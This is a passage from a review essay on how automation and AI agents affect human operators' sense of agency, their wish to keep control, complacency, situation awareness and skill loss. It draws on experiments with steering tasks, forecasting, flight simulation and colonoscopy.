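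People seem to give the result more weight when they have trouble tracing their own influence. When the dot responded almost immediately, students could compare each command with its effect, and the help made no difference to their sense of agency. Longer delays made that comparison harder, and the result then affected their sense of agency more. This agrees with cue-integration theories, in which the more reliable cue gets more weight. Ueda and colleagues therefore expect that people steering something slow and hard to predict, such as a tanker, might keep their sense of agency beyond 90 per cent automation.

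Two examples in the review by Wen and colleagues suggest that the way a machine helps affects the sense of agency as much as the amount of help does. Operators of a remote-controlled construction machine performed better, and felt almost as much agency as under manual control, when the system blended an ideal path with their own movements. Their sense of agency dropped sharply when the system steered towards the goal instead. In a driving simulator, drivers felt less control than in manual driving even when the system corrected the steering only as the car was leaving the road, probably because they could easily detect each correction.

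Help is therefore most likely to strengthen the sense of agency in continuous tasks where the machine works towards the person's own goal, its corrections blend with her actions and she can easily see the improvement. It is more likely to weaken the sense of agency in tasks with distinct steps, especially when the machine visibly takes over a step or overrides a command. Much analytic work with a machine teammate has distinct steps. The analyst asks a question, waits and receives documents or a draft that she did not produce.

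People can also feel slightly more in control when something responds to their actions, even if the response gives them no control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had 24 volunteers press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. They warned the volunteers that the circle would sometimes stop regardless of the keypress, as it did in 90 of the 105 trials in each block. In half of these 90 trials, the circle flashed white when the volunteer pressed the key. Ratings of control over the stop averaged 6.08 out of 10 with the flash and 5.82 without it. Flashes at random moments lowered the ratings, and in a second experiment a flash from a different object did not raise them.

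The difference is small, but the flash had nothing to do with stopping the circle. Similarly, if a system highlights each document an analyst clicks on, she might feel slightly more in control of the document ranking, even though her clicks never change it.

### Instructions instead of steering

An analyst controls an AI agent indirectly, by giving an instruction that the agent acts on to produce a result. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) tested a simple version of this sequence in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. Participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved in that direction to gain or lose points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key, while in the other they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random.

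The 47 participants in the analysis underestimated the delay between their keypress and the voice, relative to their usual error, but not the delay between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response to a command but not over the final outcome. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they analysed what remained of each error after allowing for the length of the delay, and these remainders average zero across an experiment. The result shows stronger binding for the voice than for the movement, but it cannot establish that participants had no feeling of agency over the movement.

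When asked directly, however, participants who had chosen the direction mostly judged that they had caused the ghost to move, while those who had pressed the spacebar mostly judged that they had not. After a spacebar press, gaining or losing points made little difference to this judgment. A good result therefore did not give people a sense of agency when they had specified nothing, which limits how far Wen and Ueda's finding from continuous steering applies.

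The closest equivalent for an analyst is asking the machine to list every firm that shares a director with the buyer, rather than asking it to look into the shipment. This evidence suggests that she would be more likely to see herself as the cause of the result after the more specific request. But an arrow key completely determines the ghost's movement, whereas an AI agent given even a precise request still decides which registers to consult and which matches to report. The analyst might therefore attribute more of the result to herself than she controlled.

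### Reliable machines

A machine that is usually right gives people less reason to stay involved. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) studied this in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In some trials they chose the key, and in others they had to press the one the machine chose. The machine was right rarely, fairly often or very often, depending on the condition. In half the trials, it displayed its confidence in each answer. A sound followed each press, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

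The 34 people analysed underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable machine and by 127 milliseconds with the most reliable one. Reliability made a difference only when the machine displayed its confidence, and the underestimates were then 184 and 121 milliseconds respectively. Vantrepotte and colleagues take this to mean that people put in more effort, and feel more agency, when they cannot count on the machine, and that the confidence display helps them judge how much effort a decision needs.

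The explanation is plausible for effort but doubtful for agency. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their control, because answering such questions might have influenced how acceptable they later found the machine. That leaves binding as the only measure of agency. When the machine did not display its confidence, binding was stronger for choices the machine imposed (156 milliseconds) than for choices participants made freely (121 milliseconds). Binding seems more likely to have reflected attention or effort than agency here, since otherwise participants would have felt more agency over the machine's choices than over their own. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* also found no link between binding and agency when people acted with a computer.

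Participants also found the most reliable machine the most useful, so an analyst may well prefer the one that gives her the least reason to pay attention.

### Sharing and transferring control

People who control a robot arm can watch it depart from their commands. In Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 24 participants guided an arm towards objects with a joystick while the system blended their commands with its own:

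executed command = a × robot's command + (1 − a) × person's command

The robot's command always pointed straight at the goal. At *a* = 0 the person steered alone, and at *a* = 1 the robot set the direction, although the arm moved only while the person used the joystick. Participants knew that their commands were blended with the robot's, but not the level of blending in a given trial. They could usually tell two levels apart when *a* differed by 0.2 or more.

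In Collier and colleagues' study, participants agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm" as the robot's share of control increased. They felt less agency the more the arm's direction differed from the joystick's, as the comparator model predicts. Ueda and colleagues found that moderate help preserved the sense of agency, but Collier and colleagues did not. Their participants knew that the robot was helping and could see the arm move in a different direction from the one they had chosen.

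A higher sense of agency also went with longer, less efficient paths, with a correlation of 0.52 over 120 trials. This correlation pools all five levels of *a*, so it largely reflects the robot's share of control, which both straightened the path and reduced felt agency as it increased. It doesn't show that feeling in control made people take less efficient paths. Some trials combined a high robot share, a nearly optimal path and an above-neutral sense of agency.

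When participants could set *a* with a dial, they steered entirely alone in only 5 per cent of trials. The average setting was close to 0.5 in 54 per cent of trials and around 1 in 20 per cent. However, the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants did not change it after the task began, so many may have accepted the default.

Control can also pass back and forth between a driver and an automated car. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) used a simulator experiment with 33 participants to study cars that drive themselves but require a person to take over on request. It examined how these transfers affect drivers' sense of agency, trust, sense of danger, and agreement with the car's decision to hand over. Agreement should be considered separately because a driver can take back full control at a moment she would not have chosen.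 The same could happen to an analyst whose AI agent decides when to ask for her input.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways of dividing steering between driver and machine. In shared control, both applied force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the machine steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and resumed about a second after the driver let go. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the machine failed without warning and steered towards a motorcycle.

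Drivers reacted later under traded control. Slower reactions went with higher ratings of having "sufficient control", the reverse of what George and colleagues had expected. Drivers who felt in control may have watched the machine less urgently. It is equally possible that some failures seemed mild, so drivers responded late and still felt comfortable when they filled in the questionnaire afterwards. The sample was small and came from one university community, and George and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. Still, it is a reason not to use felt control as a measure of readiness to intervene.

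### Judgements without feedback

In the steering games, people saw within seconds whether they had succeeded, and knowing this influenced how much control they felt they had. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) isolated this effect in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*. Participants steered a dot around obstacles to a square that switched unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the square was white when they arrived and failed if it was blue. Their steering was almost identical in both cases, but they reported more control over the dot after succeeding.

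An analyst often gets no such signal, as when she clears the shipment and nobody opens the crates. A machine teammate could make her assessments much more accurate without her seeing any success she could take credit for. She would still notice that she had contributed less, so her sense of agency might fall further than in a game with the same division of work.

An analyst may also treat the apparent quality of a draft as the result. In the experiments by Ueda and colleagues, participants responded to how well they appeared to perform after the computer had corrected them. A draft that reads smoothly, cites many reports and has no obvious gaps could give an analyst a similar impression of success, whether or not its conclusion is right. She also cannot predict exactly what a search should return, so she may miss a mismatch that would have warned a person using a joystick.

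None of the experiments with dots, aircraft or robot arms can show which of these two opposing possibilities is correct. Researchers could test them by giving analysts the same machine-written assessment but showing only some of them the steps the machine took. They could also vary whether analysts learn if the assessment was correct before rating their control over the choice of evidence and the conclusion.

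## Why operators want to keep supervisory control

People who hand work to a machine often want to keep the power to direct and overrule it. Wenskovitch and colleagues attribute this to a feeling that they lack agency. But operators might have other reasons: they want to correct the machine's errors, they value deciding for its own sake, they distrust what they cannot steer, or they will have to answer for the result.

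### Two much-quoted remarks

Wenskovitch and colleagues support their view with two quotations. In 1988, Baron wrote that automation in the cockpit could raise the question "who is in control now, the human or the machine?" and called this the major concern of pilots. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, quote the remark as beginning with "Perhaps", which the 2021 paper omits. They add that automatic equipment flies and monitors the aircraft while giving the crew little or no trace of what it is doing. The question then has practical importance, because a pilot who wrongly believes that the autopilot is holding the altitude will leave it uncontrolled.

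Shneiderman and Plaisant wrote in their textbook on interface design that users "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge of the system". Their remark is about the feeling of being in charge, whereas Baron's is at least as much about knowing who has control.

As quoted, both remarks are experts' generalisations, with no count of pilots or users and no measure of what they would give up to keep control. They make it plausible that the wish for control is common, but they don't show the reason for it, since a pilot who wants to catch errors and one who hates feeling like a passenger would ask for the same override switch.

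### Control over two percentiles

Experiments can separate these motives by varying how much control people get. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how real high school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could use forecasts from a statistical model based on the same facts. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and earned more for more accurate forecasts.

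In the first study, 288 people each made 20 forecasts. Of those who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, only 32 per cent chose the model. The share rose to 73 per cent among those who could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, and to 76 per cent among those who could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

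| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 percentiles |

The option to adjust by up to two percentiles attracted almost as many people as the option to adjust by up to ten, although two percentiles can do very little to reduce an average error of 17.5. If participants had wanted control mainly to correct errors, the smaller adjustment should have appealed to them much less. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but not necessarily more of it. The robot-arm experiment by Collier and colleagues is consistent with this conclusion, since participants seldom chose to steer entirely alone.

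The best reason for an analyst to want to correct a machine is that the analyst has information the machine lacks. An analyst may know that the port informant was right about two earlier shipments, or that the partner agency tends to vouch for its friends, when none of this is in the machine's files. Participants in the forecasting task had no such advantage, because the model used everything they knew about the students. The experiments therefore show that people want control even when they can correct little with it, but they do not show that correcting errors is a minor motive for people with knowledge of their own.

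### The price of a decision

Control has instrumental value if a person's own decisions bring her better results, and intrinsic value if she would pay to keep the decision even if they don't. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method to separate the two.

Suppose a person can delegate a decision and face a prospect she values at $10, after allowing for risk, or decide for herself and face one she values at only $9. If she keeps the decision, then deciding must itself be worth at least $1 to her. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond their instrumental benefits.

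People could value a decision right because they want to be independent of others, enjoy power, or like to rely on themselves. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira reports experiments in France and Japan that measured how much each motive contributed. Participants in both countries put a significant intrinsic value on holding control, and only self-reliance contributed significantly to that value.

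The desire for self-reliance should persist when a teammate is a machine, even though the desire for power over other people, or for freedom from them, might fade. An analyst who wants to depend on her own reading of the evidence has the same reason to resist a machine as she has to resist a colleague. However, these experiments involved economic choices, and no participant supervised an automated system.

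They also measured the value of actual control. People might pay for a decision right because of the feeling it gives them, or because they care about being the one who decides, regardless of how it feels. Wenskovitch and colleagues' explanation requires the feeling to matter. Researchers could test it by asking people to choose between real control they barely notice and a button that makes them feel in charge but does nothing.

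### Trust and steering

People are often willing to trust machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and point to how widely they already rely on it to choose films, flights and partners. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that most people were willing to use an algorithm before they had seen it perform, but that seeing it make mistakes put them off. They lost confidence in it more quickly than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake, and avoided it even after watching it outperform the human.

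In a later explanation that doesn't rely on distrust, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggest that people take risks in pursuit of exceptional accuracy, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*. A statistical model is reliably a little wrong, while a person may be far off or almost exactly right. Someone who cares only about near-perfect answers could sensibly gamble on the person. This could explain why people reject a model outright, but it does not easily explain why so many of them accept it once they are allowed to move its forecasts by two percentiles.

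The best evidence that steering affects trust comes from the third study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Researchers randomly assigned 818 people to use a model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, participants learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again.

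The model was the same in every group, so being able to steer it raised people's opinion of it without making it any better. This supports the idea that people distrust what they cannot steer. The same effect could mislead an analyst. If she can reorder the machine's list of port reports, she may come to trust the search that produced it, even though reordering does not affect which reports the machine found.

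In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the effect is not limited to machines.

Pagliari and colleagues treat the sense of agency as central to this process. They argue that operators who feel less agency find the system less acceptable, and that those who find it unacceptable may never delegate to it. They cite one study that linked a reduced sense of agency directly to lower acceptability. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' study, however, participants rated the most reliable machine the most useful despite weaker binding, so good performance may make up for some loss of control.

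### Delegating to AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a whole task, so people have to decide how much of it to hand over as well as whether to take the agent's advice. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine scenarios, each from a different area of life, such as travel, health, money or work. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones.

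People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more or wanted it to take the lead, and less if they feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling. Privacy worries were not independently linked to how much automation people wanted. In their own words, many respondents described what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work while a person stays involved, oversees it or has the final say.

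The link between trust and delegation fits the idea that people keep control because they distrust the machine. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether trust or delegation came first, and people who already like automation may give favourable answers to both questions. The worry about fulfilment fits better with the idea that people value control for its own sake, since that worry would remain even if the agent made no mistakes.

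Studies of professional work find a similar preference for sharing control with machines. Wheeler and colleagues describe an audit by Shao and others of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. Wang and others (2021) studied how much automation data scientists want and, according to Wenskovitch and colleagues, found no need for complete automation.

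In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams had shared their chats and documents with an AI agent. The agent could start work unasked, for example by filing a software bug after reading a discussion. Users' acceptance of this initiative depended on how they thought it would affect their own agency, and they felt that the agent should earn autonomy step by step. Granting autonomy gradually is close to how a manager treats a new employee, and it makes sense as a way to limit errors while a machine's reliability is unknown. This view also implies that some of the demand for control should disappear as the machine builds a good record.

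*The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) studied interviewers, whose work is closer to an analyst's because they must decide in the moment which answers to pursue. Eighteen people each conducted one simulated interview alone and two with AI help. One version of the AI offered keywords on request, and the other suggested complete questions unprompted. The interviewers used the AI for support but resisted it as an assessor or competitor. This resistance has more to do with professional standing than with accuracy. An analyst may most resist the Judge's role, in which the machine comments on the quality of her reasoning.

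### Answering for the judgement

An analyst who signs an assessment can expect questions about it later, so she has a reason to want control over what she will have to defend. The experiments on responsibility that Wenskovitch and colleagues cite are only indirect evidence for this motive, because most tested whether people feel less responsible when they have less control, rather than whether they want more control when they have more responsibility.

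In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), pairs of volunteers took turns as "agent" and "victim". On each trial, the agent pressed one of two keys. One earned her money by taking it from the victim or, in another group, by giving the victim a painful electric shock. The other did no harm and earned nothing. A tone followed either key press. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the experimenter looked away. In the other, the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

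Agents estimated the interval before the tone at 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and at 437 milliseconds under orders. A second experiment, in which the harm was always a shock, gave almost the same result. Its participants rated their responsibility at 87 per cent on average for free choices and 35 per cent for ordered ones. Orders also weakened the brain's early response to the tone.

Caspar and colleagues used interval estimates because people who have harmed someone may play down their responsibility to avoid blame. Critics dispute what such estimates measure, but here the estimates and participants' ratings of their own responsibility support the same conclusion. However, the estimates made under orders did not differ from those for passive movements, whereas participants rated their responsibility at only 18 per cent for passive movements, about half the figure for obeying an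 order. Following an order reduced people's sense of responsibility without removing it.

A machine's recommendation is much weaker than an order from someone standing beside the analyst. It becomes more like an order if managers expect analysts to accept the machine's conclusions and make them justify every disagreement.

Giving orders may also reduce the sense of agency. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) added a "commander" who told the agent whether to shock the victim. Binding was weaker for agents who obeyed than for agents who chose, and weaker for commanders who gave orders than for commanders who acted themselves. An analyst who instructs an AI agent resembles the commander. If the result carries over, she will feel less agency over the analysis than if she had done it herself. She also has no human subordinate to share the responsibility.

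In *Experience of agency and sense of responsibility*, Moretto, Walsh and Haggard (2011) come closer to testing how responsibility affects agency. They placed simple hand movements in scenarios with unpredictable moral or economic consequences. Binding, their measure of agency, was stronger in the moral scenarios, and stronger for severely bad outcomes than for moderately bad ones. People may therefore feel more agency over an action when more is at stake, but the experiment did not show that higher stakes make them want more control.

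Wenskovitch and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Li and others as support for the idea that the sense of agency underpins responsibility. They say participants felt more responsible when told that a game was uncontrollable, but that would contradict the idea, and they have almost certainly reversed the result. A later paper from Li's group, *The Neural Basis of Responsibility Attribution in Decision-Making* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2013), mentions what appears to be the same experiment, a gambling task that examined how perceived control affects the sense of responsibility. It groups the result with an earlier finding that people feel more responsible when they work alone than with teammates.

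In the 2013 experiment, fifteen people believed they were playing a timing game with a partner, although the researchers had arranged the results in advance. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their pride at 7.7 when both players had done well, 6.9 when the team had won because of them alone, and 3.7 when it had won because of the partner. An analyst whose machine teammate does most of the work may likewise take little pride in a correct assessment that bears her name.

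### When the machine is better

A supervisor's wish for control can lead to worse results when the machine makes better decisions than she does. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a bargaining game in *Choose Your Agent*. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from a language model that was better at the game than people are. An Advisor proposed a trade for the player to accept or change, a Coach criticised the player's own proposal, and a Delegate traded on the player's behalf. Players could also ignore the help and act alone.

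Forty-four per cent of participants liked the Advisor best and 19 per cent liked the Delegate best, but only access to the Delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. The model's proposals created more value than the players' own in every condition, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed, overrode or ignored them.

The result is strong evidence against assuming that people choose the amount of control that serves them best. It applies most directly where everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome. The chips in the game had fixed values, so Zhu and colleagues could calculate how much each trade was worth. Nobody can score an assessment of a suspicious shipment this way until someone opens the crates. The evidence that delegating helped individual players was also weaker than the evidence that it helped groups.

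Control can improve accuracy, too, if people would otherwise refuse the machine's help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* acknowledges that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were nevertheless more accurate than those who could not, because more of them used the model. The average error in such a group is:

average error = (share using the model × error with the model) + (share working alone × error alone)

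Suppose the model is off by 17.5 percentiles when left unchanged and 18 when people adjust it, while people working alone are off by 23 (the last two figures are invented). If 32 per cent accept an unchangeable model, as in the first study, the average error is 0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 23 = 21.2. If 76 per cent accept an adjustable one, it is 0.76 × 18 + 0.24 × 23 = 19.2. Letting people adjust the model reduces the average error by two percentiles, even though the adjusted forecasts are slightly worse than the unchanged ones. An organisation that could compel everyone to use the unchanged model would reduce the error further, to 17.5.

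The usual argument for keeping human control, even when the machine is more accurate, is that someone must still answer for the judgement. The machine's average accuracy does not help an analyst explain to a minister why she cleared a particular ship. She needs to know which reports the conclusion rests on, and she must be able to change the conclusion if one of them turns out to be false.

That claim has limits, because if the analyst's changes usually make the machine's assessments worse, having to answer for them is a reason to make fewer. She needs the means to check the machine's work and the power to reject it, but not to rewrite every step. Many of the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted roughly this arrangement, with a person keeping final authority over work that an agent carries out.

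Final authority is of little use, however, if the analyst cannot inspect the evidence or has no time to. Her organisation could then hold her responsible for a conclusion she had no real chance to correct, even though the ratings in the coercion experiment suggest that she might not feel very responsible for it.

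## How supervisors miss and mishandle machine failures

When a machine fails, its supervisor has to notice the failure, understand it and take back the task. All of this is harder for people who no longer control the task directly, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Being able to override the machine does not solve this problem, because a supervisor who has not noticed the failure will not know that she needs to intervene.

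Suppose again that the machine discards the port informant's report as a duplicate. The analyst must notice that it is missing, see why it matters and redo every part of the analysis that depended on the incomplete file.

### A green light that stays on

Some supervisors miss failures because watching is tiring. According to vigilance research reviewed for the US Army in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), even highly motivated operators find it difficult to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what they write, and an analyst could tick a box marked "sources checked" the same way.

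Supervisors also stop checking the machine because they assume it is working. Researchers call this complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people did four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

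*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure for a group of 24 participants. The display had four gauges with constantly moving pointers. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions made a pointer drift away from its normal position. If the automated routine detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the routine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key. The routine's reliability stayed constant across blocks for some participants and changed from one block to the next for others.

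| Reliability of the routine | Malfunctions it caught per block | Malfunctions left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Participants started at a similar level, but in every block after the first, those working with varying reliability caught far more of the malfunctions left to them than those working with constant reliability, a statistically significant difference. After the fourth block, the participants with varying reliability caught more than 80 per cent.

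The constant routine's failure rate made no significant difference. The groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but people relaxed even when the machine missed almost half of what it was meant to catch. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an idea of a device when they first use it and stop revising that idea if the device keeps behaving the same way. By this reasoning, an analyst may pay less attention to a machine that misses one relevant report every day than to one whose results are visibly good on Monday and poor on Tuesday.

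For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. Participants who had worked with a routine of constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other participants.

In the 1993 research, Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The drifting pointers were therefore easy enough to see, and people with three tasks missed them because they were attending to the joystick and the fuel. In the 1992 version, the researchers encouraged this by telling participants that the routine would do the monitoring and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks, although they also warned that the routine would miss some malfunctions.

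This kind of complacency is partly a sensible response to what people have been asked to do. An organisation that installs a machine teammate and then expects more assessments from its analysts each week is giving them much the same instructions.

Another experiment in the 1992 report suggests that complicated work is harder to supervise. The computer took over one task at a time and occasionally performed it slightly badly, and participants reported afterwards what they had noticed. They reported 50 per cent of the irregularities in the joystick task and 40 per cent in gauge monitoring, but only 25 per cent in fuel management, which involved several tanks and pumps. Only six people supervised each task, so the exact figures are unreliable.

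An analyst's machine is more complicated than a set of fuel pumps, and when it discards a report, there is no drifting pointer for the analyst to notice. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026), describes a similar risk for researchers who use AI to extract data from published studies. They may believe they have considered everything known about a study when the AI has read only the main article, not the supplements, earlier versions or stored data. Macnamara calls this the "illusion of exploratory breadth", a concept from earlier work by Messeri and Crockett, and recommends measuring it but has no measurements yet.

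### Knowing the facts but not what they mean

Supervisors can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the order to close, and the operators needed several hours to work out what was happening. Similarly, an analyst might read "all sources searched" when the machine has only sent the queries.

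To diagnose a failure, people need situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of a situation, what it means and how it is likely to develop. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects this awareness, using a task unusually close to an analyst's. Participants solved navigation problems by choosing between options rather than steering. They had help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions based on stored rules. Depending on the condition, they decided alone, took the system's advice into account, or left some or all of the decision to the system. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide without it.

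Participants who had relied on the system took longer to decide after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The loss affected comprehension more than perception. People who had worked with the automation still knew the basic facts of the problem but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the decision.

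Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who have to choose a route compare the options and work out how the facts bear on each one, but people given a recommended route can read the same facts without making that comparison.

Endsley and Kiris's participants had no controls to handle, so the experiment answers the objection that cockpit research may not apply to analysts because pilots may do badly after an autopilot fails from being out of practice at handling the controls. Endsley and Kiris explain their results without referring to the sense of agency.

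The experiment is less informative about the kind of failure analysts face. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in an assessment that takes days, and the expert system's failure was hard to overlook because it left participants to decide alone. Their poorer comprehension is more worrying, because an analyst must understand the situation to suspect a failure. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) later explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

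An experiment with airline pilots shows in more detail what people stop thinking about when a machine proposes the answer. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots to reroute flights around bad weather, randomly assigning ten to each of three versions of a planning program. In the sketching version, pilots drew routes point by point while the computer calculated the time, fuel and best altitudes. The on-request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all these tools and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

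The first flight had to avoid a line of thunderstorms, and all 30 pilots chose to pass north of it. The computer's route passed close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots in the on-request version took that route, as did nine of the ten in the automatic version. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose it, while six stayed farther from the storm.

Layton and colleagues traced this difference to one point on the map, where pilots could either turn towards their destination, near the storm, or keep clear of it for longer. Pilots who sketched had to choose one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on that point and began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and concluded that it was fine.

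All these routes were reasonable, so nobody had made a mistake. But people who were given a finished route had no occasion to raise a useful doubt. Layton and colleagues object to calling this overreliance, because the label does not explain which thought people failed to have or why. Similarly, an analyst who copies passages out of each report may stop at a date or a weight that she would pass over in a summary.

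Working by hand also had drawbacks. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes went south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later than on a northern route. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who had the computer's suggestions, 19 went north.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

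In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest part of a job while depriving them of the practice they need to do it. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who therefore have to act in abnormal conditions, when the task is hardest. Because the machine handles the ordinary cases, operators also have fewer chances to learn what normal looks like.

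The first generation of supervisors can cope because they used to run the process by hand. According to Hawley and colleagues, Bainbridge feared that industry was "riding on the skills" of these people and asked where their successors would learn them. Simulators help, but nobody can program them with unforeseen faults.

The same argument would apply to analysts who screen shipments. Suppose a machine clears the routine shipments and passes on only the odd ones. An experienced analyst learned to recognise odd shipments by reading hundreds of routine manifests, but a newcomer sees only those the machine selects. When the machine fails on a case unlike any it has handled before, the newcomer must take over without the machine's speed or her predecessor's experience.

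Short periods of automation do not necessarily impair performance. In the experiment where Parasuraman and colleagues automated one task at a time, participants alternated between ten minutes of automated work and ten minutes of doing everything by hand. They performed about as well after the automated periods as before them.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a more demanding task, in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some students worked without help, and the others had one of three aids. The simplest diagnosed faults, another also recommended what to do about them, and the most automated one carried out the whole repair procedure once the student had confirmed it. Students who had used the most automated aid had difficulty returning to manual work. They had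 kept the final decision but given up the steps before it, like an analyst who signs a finished draft.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experts can lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

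A fall of six percentage points is large for a skill that matters so much to patients. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the endoscopists' workload could explain some of the fall. It also covers only the quick recognition of shapes on a screen, which is a small part of what analysts do. It is still better evidence of skill loss than any laboratory task, because it observed practised specialists doing their normal work.

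Much shorter exposure can also worsen people's later performance without the machine. The Decoder reports on randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total, using mathematical problems and reading comprehension tasks. People did better while they had an AI assistant, but when they worked without it after 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone from the start.

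Ten minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions. More likely, the people working alone gained some practice, and those with the assistant became less willing to struggle. For an analyst, losing persistence could matter more than missing practice, because taking over a failed analysis means working through raw reports she had not expected to read.

Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. Among the developers who had AI, learning depended on how they used it. The researchers identified six patterns of use, and in three of them the developers stayed mentally engaged and learned well despite having help.

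INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment in which some students could ask for AI help whenever they liked, while the system regulated help for others. Students with help on demand completed 24 per cent fewer training games. They asked for help about five times per game in the first week and more than twice as often by the twelfth, although many said asking made the training less rewarding. The help harmed learning when it replaced effort on problems of suitable difficulty, and had little effect when the problems were trivial or far too hard.

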